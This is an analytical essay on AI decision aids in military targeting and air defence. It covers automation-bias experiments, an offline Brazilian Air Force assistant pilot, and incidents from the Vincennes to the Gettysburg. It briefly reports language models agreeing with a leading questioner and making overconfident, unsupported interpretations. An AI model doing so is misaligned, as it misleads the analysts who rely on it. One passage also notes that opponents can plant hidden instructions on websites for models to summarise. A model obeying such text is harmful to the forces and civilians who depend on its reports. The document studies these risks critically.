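Human staff drop such words too, especially when a commander wants one line. One difference is that a model can shorten thousands of reports in the time an officer needs for a few. Another is that an officer who wrote the line herself may remember the stalls when someone asks about civilians.

A leading question can produce the same omission. Manson notes that these models tend to agree with the questioner. An analyst who asks for evidence that the building is a command post will probably get the 2019 report and may not learn about the stalls. If she asks what the building is used for, she is more likely to get both. The first answer looks independent but largely repeats her own assumption. Manson mentions having the model check its answer before showing it as one possible guardrail, but a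 second pass over the same passages with the same question may well repeat the omission.

Links to the original reports would let the planner recover the missing words if she had time to follow them. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the work behind strike decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it.

### Two small tests on military material

There are few public tests of language models on military material. In September 2026, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch described an assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts that runs entirely offline, because the analysts can't send classified pictures to a company's servers. The assistant divides technical manuals into passages, finds the 20 that best match a question, re-ranks them and gives the model at most five. It also accepts images.

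The test used ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas, based on a manual for identifying electronic equipment such as radars. Four trained image analysts answered them and could consult only the manual. Three language models running on a laptop then answered the same questions twice, once with only the letter of each answer and once with an added justification of two to four lines.

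| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 26, 42, 23, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

Dantas and colleagues write that their system "matches the human score (8/10)", but 8 was the lowest score among the four analysts, whose average was 9.5. The reported time of 7.1 minutes also comes from the version that gave no reasons. The same model took about 20 minutes when it gave the justifications an analyst would need to check its answers, which was longer than the fastest analyst took. Llama 3.1 did worse when it had to justify its answers. The paper suggests that an early mistake in the written reasoning biases the final answer towards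 that mistake. This is plausible, but the difference was two questions, and the two versions also used different randomness settings.

None of the analysts used the assistant, so the study can't show whether it would help or mislead them. The study also didn't test whether the models could identify a radar in a photograph. The analysts did that task without AI, as a baseline for a later trial, and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7. Dantas and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. The models are small and more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. However, a unit with only a laptop and no network connection may have to use something similar.

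When a user rates an answer badly and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a rule for later answers. This feature should be tested separately. In the example given, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them. A user who complained that the answers hedged too much might similarly cause the software to drop "possibly" from later reports.

In the other test, Dietzsch and Elcio Shiguemori used models that handle both images and text to monitor suspicious air traffic. According to Dantas and colleagues' summary of this 2026 work, such models may make overconfident errors, follow instructions inconsistently and offer interpretations that the evidence doesn't support. They conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model for operational use. Dietzsch took part in both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

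### When an opponent shapes the evidence

An opponent can cause many of these errors deliberately. Armies have long built dummy tanks and aircraft, and a dummy that fools a person looking at a photograph may well fool a model too. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a crew can falsify either. A transmitter that imitates satellite-navigation signals can make nearby receivers calculate the wrong position, which corrupts every report that relies on it. Someone with access to the data can mislabel training images or alter database entries. Even without access, an opponent can plant false stories or hidden instructions for a language model on public websites that the model will later summarise.

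A decoy that fools one analyst may not fool another, but if twenty headquarters use the same model, a decoy that works against one copy will probably work against the others. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to expect jamming, cyber attacks and attacks on satellites in most future operations, and to test AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training.

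Staff usually guard against deception by checking whether sources agree. Agreement means little when the reports are copies of one another, and it can mislead even when the sensors are separate and the provenance of every report is sound. Suppose one in ten suspected sites holds a missile launcher. Each of three sensors reports a launcher at 75% of the sites that have one and, by mistake, at 15% of those that don't. If the mistakes are independent, a site reported by all three sensors has a 93% probability of holding a launcher, as in the earlier aircraft example.

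Now suppose the opponent puts decoys at 5% of the empty sites, and each sensor reports a decoy as a launcher just as often as it reports a real one. The chance of three positive reports at an empty site rises from 0.15³, or about 0.3%, to 0.05 × 0.75³ + 0.95 × 0.15³, or about 2.4%. Three positive reports therefore give only a 66% probability that the site has a launcher. More sensors of the same kind could never raise this above 69%, because none of them can tell a decoy from a launcher. One more positive report from a different kind of sensor, which is no more likely to report a launcher at a decoy than at any other empty site, would raise it from 66% to 91%.

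An opponent who knows which sources the other side trusts can plant false information in all of them. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied planners coordinated dummy landing craft for German intelligence to photograph, false radio traffic for it to intercept and reports from double agents, so that all three pointed to an invasion near Calais.

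## What experiments show about automation bias

A false label does little harm if the person who receives it notices the mistake. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people notice such mistakes, mostly with students and pilots. They call the two forms of automation bias commission errors and omission errors. An officer makes a commission error when she accepts the label "launcher" for a lorry carrying drainpipes, and an omission error when she misses a real launcher that the software did not flag.

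Lax monitoring is a habit rather than an error. An officer who has stopped comparing labels with images is monitoring laxly even when every label is right. When the system makes a mistake, this habit may lead her into either kind of error. But people can also follow wrong advice after looking carefully, if they see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. Alberdi and colleagues, who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" obscures these differences and can lead organisations to choose remedies that don't address the cause.

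### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flying tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of its kind. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and which buttons to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

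The aid gave correct advice on 88 of the 100 events, no advice on six that needed a response, and a wrong instruction on the other six. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the average scores.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
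| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.9 (65%) | no instructions to follow |
| Correct out of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so those events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed 41% of them, apparently because they waited for the aid to announce them. Almost a quarter of the aided group followed all six wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each one was wrong.

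According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the group without the aid performed better, but in the NASA report the aided group has the higher total. Both can be true if the abstract refers to the events on which the aid failed. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and reduced them by about six on the 12 where it failed, for a net gain of five. The unaided group's total adds up only if it includes full marks for the six wrong instructions, which that group never received. Whether five extra correct responses justify the aid depends on how serious each error is, and they would not if following a wrong instruction meant firing at an airliner.

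The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%. They relied heavily on it even though they believed it missed nearly one event in five, so a more accurate idea of its error rate might not have helped them much.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. The pilots later agreed that the message alone was not enough reason for a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An inquiry into a mistaken strike should therefore be cautious about even an officer's honest recollection that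 she checked the other sources.

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in omission or commission errors between pairs and people working alone. The co-pilots had to do arithmetic as well as monitoring, which is realistic because a second officer in an operations room also has other work. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but had no effect on omissions.

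### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) used a military task and a much larger sample: 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from features such as wing and tail shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features partly or wholly hidden.

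In most rounds, respondents then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right. They mainly measured switching, meaning how often people changed their answer after receiving advice.

The researchers expected reliance on AI to be highest among people who know a little about it, because they may be overconfident about what it can do. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, and those who know a lot may recognise its limits. The results roughly fit this pattern when people were scored on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the lowest scores, 25% at the peak and 16% at the highest scores. For familiarity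 alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

The right-hand end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways that affect how they take advice. An army therefore can't infer from the curve that a short course will make its officers rely on AI too much, or that a longer course will prevent this.

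Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a person who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the advice well. Respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, or 53%, barely above the 50% they would get by guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an adviser that has apparently been tested extensively. People who got all the practice pictures right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right.

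People switched their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only rounds that included AI advice and showed enough features to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

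Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. The advice was right about half the time, so doubling the percentages roughly corrects for this.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
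| Share if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice, drawn from both groups. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. These adjustments had little effect, since halving the denominator without them gives almost the same figures. The best figure for how often a cadet followed wrong advice is about 8%.

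The 8% figure may understate the influence of wrong advice, because some cadets had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. If people identified aircraft as accurately in these trials as in practice, wrong advice overturned about a tenth of the cadets' correct answers and a third of the civilians'.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and they conclude that this was much more common than following wrong advice. This result needs more caution than the other, because they define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would apparently count as having rejected right advice.

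The numbers support that reading. The cadets' 44.4% represents 229 trials. If the advice was right in half of the 516 trials, cadets "rejected" it in 89% of the cases where it was right. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they probably agreed with the advice in most of these supposed rejections. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

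The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. Military education is a plausible cause, but the study can't establish it because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point or civilian life. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The civilians answered three years earlier, in 2022, when most people had less experience with AI. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with 52% for civilians, and a score from five pictures is a crude way to adjust for that difference.

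The survey did not measure omission errors, because respondents always received advice before they could change an answer. It therefore can't show whether cadets would notice an aircraft that the software failed to flag. Respondents also took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the survey, and no one's life depended on their answers.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when it was still in training (4.6%). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A testing record is useful information in most organisations, but it wasn't in the experiment, because the advice was right about half the time in both cases. Cadets who respond to evidence of testing can also be misled by a certificate that doesn't reflect the conditions in which they use the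 software.

### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

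A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
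| Changed decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance had little effect. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its response in a text box. The small difference makes the result more relevant to military software, most of which displays text and symbols.

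Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was random and therefore worthless as evidence. A watch officer may likewise become more confident when software confirms her first impression, feeling that she has a second opinion. If she turns out to be right, nobody counts the episode as an error.

Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task did not resemble real military identification and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people deferred more to a machine than they would have to a person. The task was hard, and participants' average confidence before the advice was only about 55 out of 100. Those who had forgotten a symbol had some reason to consider the advice, but participants gave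 too much weight to an adviser with no known record of being right.

### What officers say about trust

A study of Israeli military personnel found the opposite bias, algorithm aversion. Its two experiments tested 2,015 people using a detailed replica of an AI system used in targeting. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the aversion was strong, especially in scenarios with high expected harm to civilians, and weaker when the software explained its recommendations. The military sample and realistic interface make this evidence more relevant to targeting than a test of memory for symbols.

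How to interpret a rejection depends on what the participants were rejecting. An aircraft identification is right or wrong, so an observer can tell whether someone was right to reject it. A recommendation to strike also involves a judgement about how much civilian harm is acceptable. An officer who believes the software's identification but refuses to strike a crowded building may disagree with the recommendation without misjudging the software's accuracy.

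*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Most were between 36 and 55. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a hypothetical military AI system. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and regulation. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

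On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes, and they preferred some human control and international regulation. Lushenko (2024) wrote in the commentary *Trust but verify* that service members generally question the merits of teaming up with machines. The survey answers suggest that officers are discriminating users, but the officers did not have to accept or reject any advice.

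The same reservation applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions. Participants advised by a machine often questioned its grasp of morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not realise it. The pilots who shut down an engine held sensible views about fire warnings, but those views did not predict their actions.

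### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the studies count different cases. Holbrook and colleagues' 58% and 67% cover only cases in which the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues' 3.9% covers all advice, right and wrong. Rough estimates of how often wrong advice overturned correct answers, a tenth of the time for cadets and a third for civilians, allow a fairer comparison, though Holbrook's participants still deferred much more.

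The remaining difference probably depends on whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants could check it only against their memory of a symbol that had vanished. In the easier aircraft rounds, respondents had seen enough of the aircraft to identify it and had a guide to the features. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them but still followed 65% of the wrong instructions, perhaps because they were also using a joystick and were too busy to look at the gauges.

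The stakes also affect how readily people defer to a system, though not always in the same direction. The Israeli personnel were especially reluctant to accept recommendations when many civilians might die. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, although they still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Such reluctance protects civilians when a system wrongly labels them as targets, but not when people reject correct information that an aircraft is civilian, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

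Many of these experiments also tested unusually inaccurate systems. In the aircraft studies and the drone-strike simulation, the machine's advice was no better than chance. A military would probably reject a system that poor after its first exercise. The results show how people treat advice from an untested system, but not how an officer behaves after six months with software that is nearly always right.

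### When a better machine brings a smaller gain

People who rarely see a machine make a mistake may stop looking for mistakes, which cancels some of the benefit of the machine's accuracy. The rate of undetected errors is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Machine's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Outputs that are wrong and get through |
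|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 20% | 3.2% |

Suppose a headquarters replaces the machine in the first row with one that makes a fifth as many errors. If reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, the rate of uncaught errors also falls to a fifth, or 0.4%. If they relax and catch only 20%, the rate is 1.6%, and most of the expected gain is lost. The headquarters is still better off, because a machine that errs 2% of the time can't produce more than 2% uncaught errors, even with no review. If the new machine erred 4% of the time, the same decline in vigilance would leave the headquarters worse off than before.

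Some evidence suggests that reliability lowers vigilance. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. That comparison concerns consistency as well as accuracy, because people remember to check an aid that sometimes performs badly. It doesn't show that every improvement in accuracy makes people less careful, and it gives no basis for a drop from 80% to 20%.

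Reviewers may also catch fewer of a better model's errors because those errors are harder to spot. The model probably eliminates obvious mistakes first, such as confusing a bus with a tank. Even an attentive person may miss the ones that remain, such as mistaking a good decoy for a real target or failing to recognize that an old building has a new use.

A decline in checking can even be reasonable. A reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs catches 80 errors with the machine in the first row, but only 16 with the machine in the second. Her commander may have better uses for her time if an error means a wasted drone flight, but probably not if it means a strike on a clinic. The danger is that vigilance may fall as errors become rarer, regardless of how much harm each one does.

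### Bias or orders

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson describes an Army targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round, and clicked "accept, accept, accept" on possible targets with little idea why it had flagged them. He may have shown automation bias by trusting the software more than its accuracy warranted, but nobody can tell without knowing how many of the targets were wrong. If nearly all of its suggestions were correct, approving nearly all of them was the right result, even if he did it in a risky way.

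Working conditions could also explain the clicking. At the Maven exercise's goal of one decision every 72 seconds, an officer would handle 50 targets an hour. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check six and must let the other 44 through unchecked. Even if she catches 80% of the errors among those six, she will catch fewer than 10% of the errors overall. An observer would see her approve one target after another, as someone with severe automation bias would, but she may distrust the software and wish she had time to check it.

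Orders and quotas can have the same effect. An officer may accept every detection with a score above 0.9 because procedure requires it. If her superiors judge her by the number of targets she approves, she has an incentive to approve rather than reject them. Kahn and colleagues attribute errors caused by following procedure to senior decisions rather than the operator's bias, and suggest team experiments to study the problem.

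Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same officers the same images and changing one condition at a time. If errors fall when the officers have ten minutes instead of one, the time limit was at least partly responsible. If errors persist when the officers have plenty of time and no quota, individual bias is a better explanation. The experiments on students and cadets allowed only seconds for some responses, and the drone-strike experiments showed the marked images only briefly but let people take as long as they liked to answer. None of them included a commander demanding more targets. The participants also knew that a mistake would not kill a civilian or lead to an inquiry, and they might have been more careful if it could.

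Telling officers that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check the automation. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

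Individual bias and organisational pressure can also reinforce each other. A commander whose automation bias leads her to overestimate the software may assign fewer reviewers and expect faster approvals. Under that time pressure, her staff may approve wrong targets even if none of them shares her confidence in the software.

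## Air defence and the identification of aircraft in minutes

When a crew defends a ship or a base against air attack, the distance and speed of the approaching aircraft limit how long it has to decide whether to fire. An aircraft that appears on radar 47 nautical miles away and approaches at 380 knots arrives in a little over seven minutes. The crew must decide sooner than that because its missiles need enough distance to intercept the aircraft. It risks killing people in a harmless aircraft if it fires, and the deaths of its own people if it waits.

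How certain a crew should be before firing on a track depends on what else the track could be, as a rough calculation shows. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Suppose a crew expects the same toll from a successful attack, and its own missiles never miss. If the track could otherwise be an airliner with 290 people aboard, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is above 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. If it could otherwise be a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/(2 + 37), or 5%. A track marked 74% hostile would therefore justify firing if the alternative were the fighter, but not if it were the airliner.

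Few people would accept 5% as grounds for shooting at their own side. The calculation also leaves out a ship's other defences, which are a good reason to hold fire. If guns and decoys would stop nine out of ten attackers that get past the missiles, the expected harm from waiting falls to a tenth and the threshold for the fighter rises to 35%. Waiting also allows more evidence to arrive, but this helps only if somebody looks at it.

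### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun.

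The track had a bad label from the start, because standing instructions required crews to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator did so as soon as the Airbus crossed the coast. The general in charge of American forces in the region later ordered that rule corrected.

An IFF error then led the crew to identify the supposed enemy aircraft as an F-14. The identification supervisor's IFF panel displayed replies only from a selected area, which did not move with the aircraft. He selected the Airbus at take-off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the panel was still set to the airfield after the Airbus had left. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The panel briefly showed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus sent only a civilian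 code. The supervisor had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was running 27 minutes late. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display in front of the captain.

By the last minute, the crew's picture and the system's data had little in common.

| | On the Aegis tapes | As crew members reported or remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
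| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF | A civilian code | A military code as well |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |

The large displays could not show altitude, but the individual consoles could. The captain's chief adviser on air warfare had a console directly in front of him, but instead of checking the altitude there, he relied on what petty officers called out over the internal voice circuit. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". An inexperienced officer held the post that should have provided a second check. The tapes show another operator pressing the same button more than 20 times while he waited for this officer to complete a firing sequence. One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. Captain Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement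 continued.

### Whether the crew rejected a correct answer

The official record doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. People had entered the identities in the system, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14", so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

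The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Aegis had measured the aircraft's height, speed and civilian code correctly, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data.

The opposing view is that the system's handling of track numbers misled the crew. *Vincennes* first numbered the Airbus 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides* numbered it 4131. The data link correctly recognised the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British ship, HMS *Manchester*, used 4474 for a friendly attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the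 attack aircraft. *The Vincennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, also examines the swapped numbers as a possible explanation.

The tapes offer some support for this. One operator had track 4474 on his console for five seconds shortly before the firing, and its speed was 448 knots, very close to the speed several sailors attributed to the Airbus. Fogarty found that no "crossover" of tracks occurred, but he meant that two aircraft never shared a number on the link at the same time. That doesn't rule out someone asking about a number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft.

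The theory is less able to explain the repeated reports. The petty officer who called out the falling altitude testified that he gave a report at every mile from about eleven miles in, and a single query under the old number would not account for them all. Fogarty's team suggested that he may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused range with altitude on his own screen. Navy medical experts thought that stress and his certainty that the aircraft was an F-14 had distorted what he perceived. Some of the memories of 7,800 feet probably date from after the missiles struck, because the falling wreck passed through that height about 33 seconds later.

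The swapped number is therefore plausible but unproven, and the system's design was partly at fault either way. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also called for more work on its displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. The IFF panel also worked as designed, but it let an operator follow one aircraft on his screen while receiving IFF replies from another. Crowe thought the false reports of a descent were unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one may have been pivotal.

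### Second opinions that added nothing

Other sources were available to *Vincennes*. On *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors judged the track to be a flight of Muslim pilgrims. Their captain, David Carlson, also decided that it was no threat, because it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar and was not heading for his ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave *Vincennes* a better picture. This resembles automation bias, except that Carlson deferred to a system on another ship without having seen its output.

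Rogers also asked his headquarters to agree to the engagement, and it did, on condition that he warn the aircraft first. But the headquarters had no usable live data link and knew only what *Vincennes* had told it, so its agreement added no new evidence, even though it sounded like confirmation.

The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility. The crew had sent five of the nine warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. The pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either, because they were climbing and talking to two air traffic controllers. The silence was weak evidence of hostility, since an airliner that had not heard the warnings would be as silent as a fighter ignoring them.

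The false picture persisted after the engagement. The ship's written report repeated that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings and found errors in the altitude, speed and route, which only the tapes corrected.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

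Fifteen years later, during the Iraq war, the software itself misidentified an aircraft. The Patriot missile system classified tracks by comparing their speed, height and path with stored descriptions of threats. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world, and the board considered them much too broad for the threat from Iraq.

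The Tornado gave no IFF reply, probably because of a power failure in its equipment. The Patriot crew believed the track was a missile coming for them and had about a minute to respond. Their training had concentrated on general threats, not on recognising false alarms. A wider air picture might have corrected the error, but the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's change of course would probably have led the software to reclassify the track.

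Ten days later another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army officer, writes in his book *Army of None* that a false ballistic-missile track had appeared, apparently because of interference between Patriot radars. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so two missiles launched immediately, although nobody had ordered it to fire. A person had decided to shoot at the Tornado, whereas in White's case, by this account, people made the launchers ready without considering what the software would do next.

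The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recognised that this was because a battery under heavy missile attack may have no time for anything else. It also judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged and probably against the ninth.

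But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, roughly 4,500 for each of those missiles. If the software had misidentified only one flight in 20,000 as a missile, it would still have made that error twice. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

### Flight 752 and a launcher that had lost north

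On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, so every bearing on its radar was wrong by 105 degrees.

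This is an extreme case of the registration error described earlier. An object 10 km from the launcher appeared almost 16 km from its true position (2 × 10 km × sin 52.5°). The error rotated the picture around the launcher but did not change distances from it, so the radar correctly showed that the aircraft was coming closer. The aircraft appeared to come from the south-west, but it had come from the direction of Tehran's main airport, to the south-east. The error did not protect the aircraft, presumably because the launcher guided its missiles by the same mistaken bearings.

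By the Iranian account, the operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but his message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without an order, but he fired less than a minute after first noticing the aircraft and again about half a minute later. Someone else in the military network could have identified the aircraft, because civil controllers had cleared the flight with the armed forces before departure. Checking the radar against one known object, such as an earlier airliner, should have exposed the misalignment well before then.

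Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its explanation calls for some caution. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated, but it blamed both the operator and the senior Iranian officials who had left the airspace open to airliners while preparing for an attack.

### USS *Gettysburg*

Newer networks have not removed the problem. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed fighter survived. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the two fighters for cruise missiles. The Navy released its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it found a rapid series of missteps after a long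 pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

The shared air picture had been unreliable for days. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found "numerous losses" of the Link 16 data link. Sailors also said that old IFF replies stayed on the screen and that replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, sometimes failed to appear. They added that some replies did not match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft.

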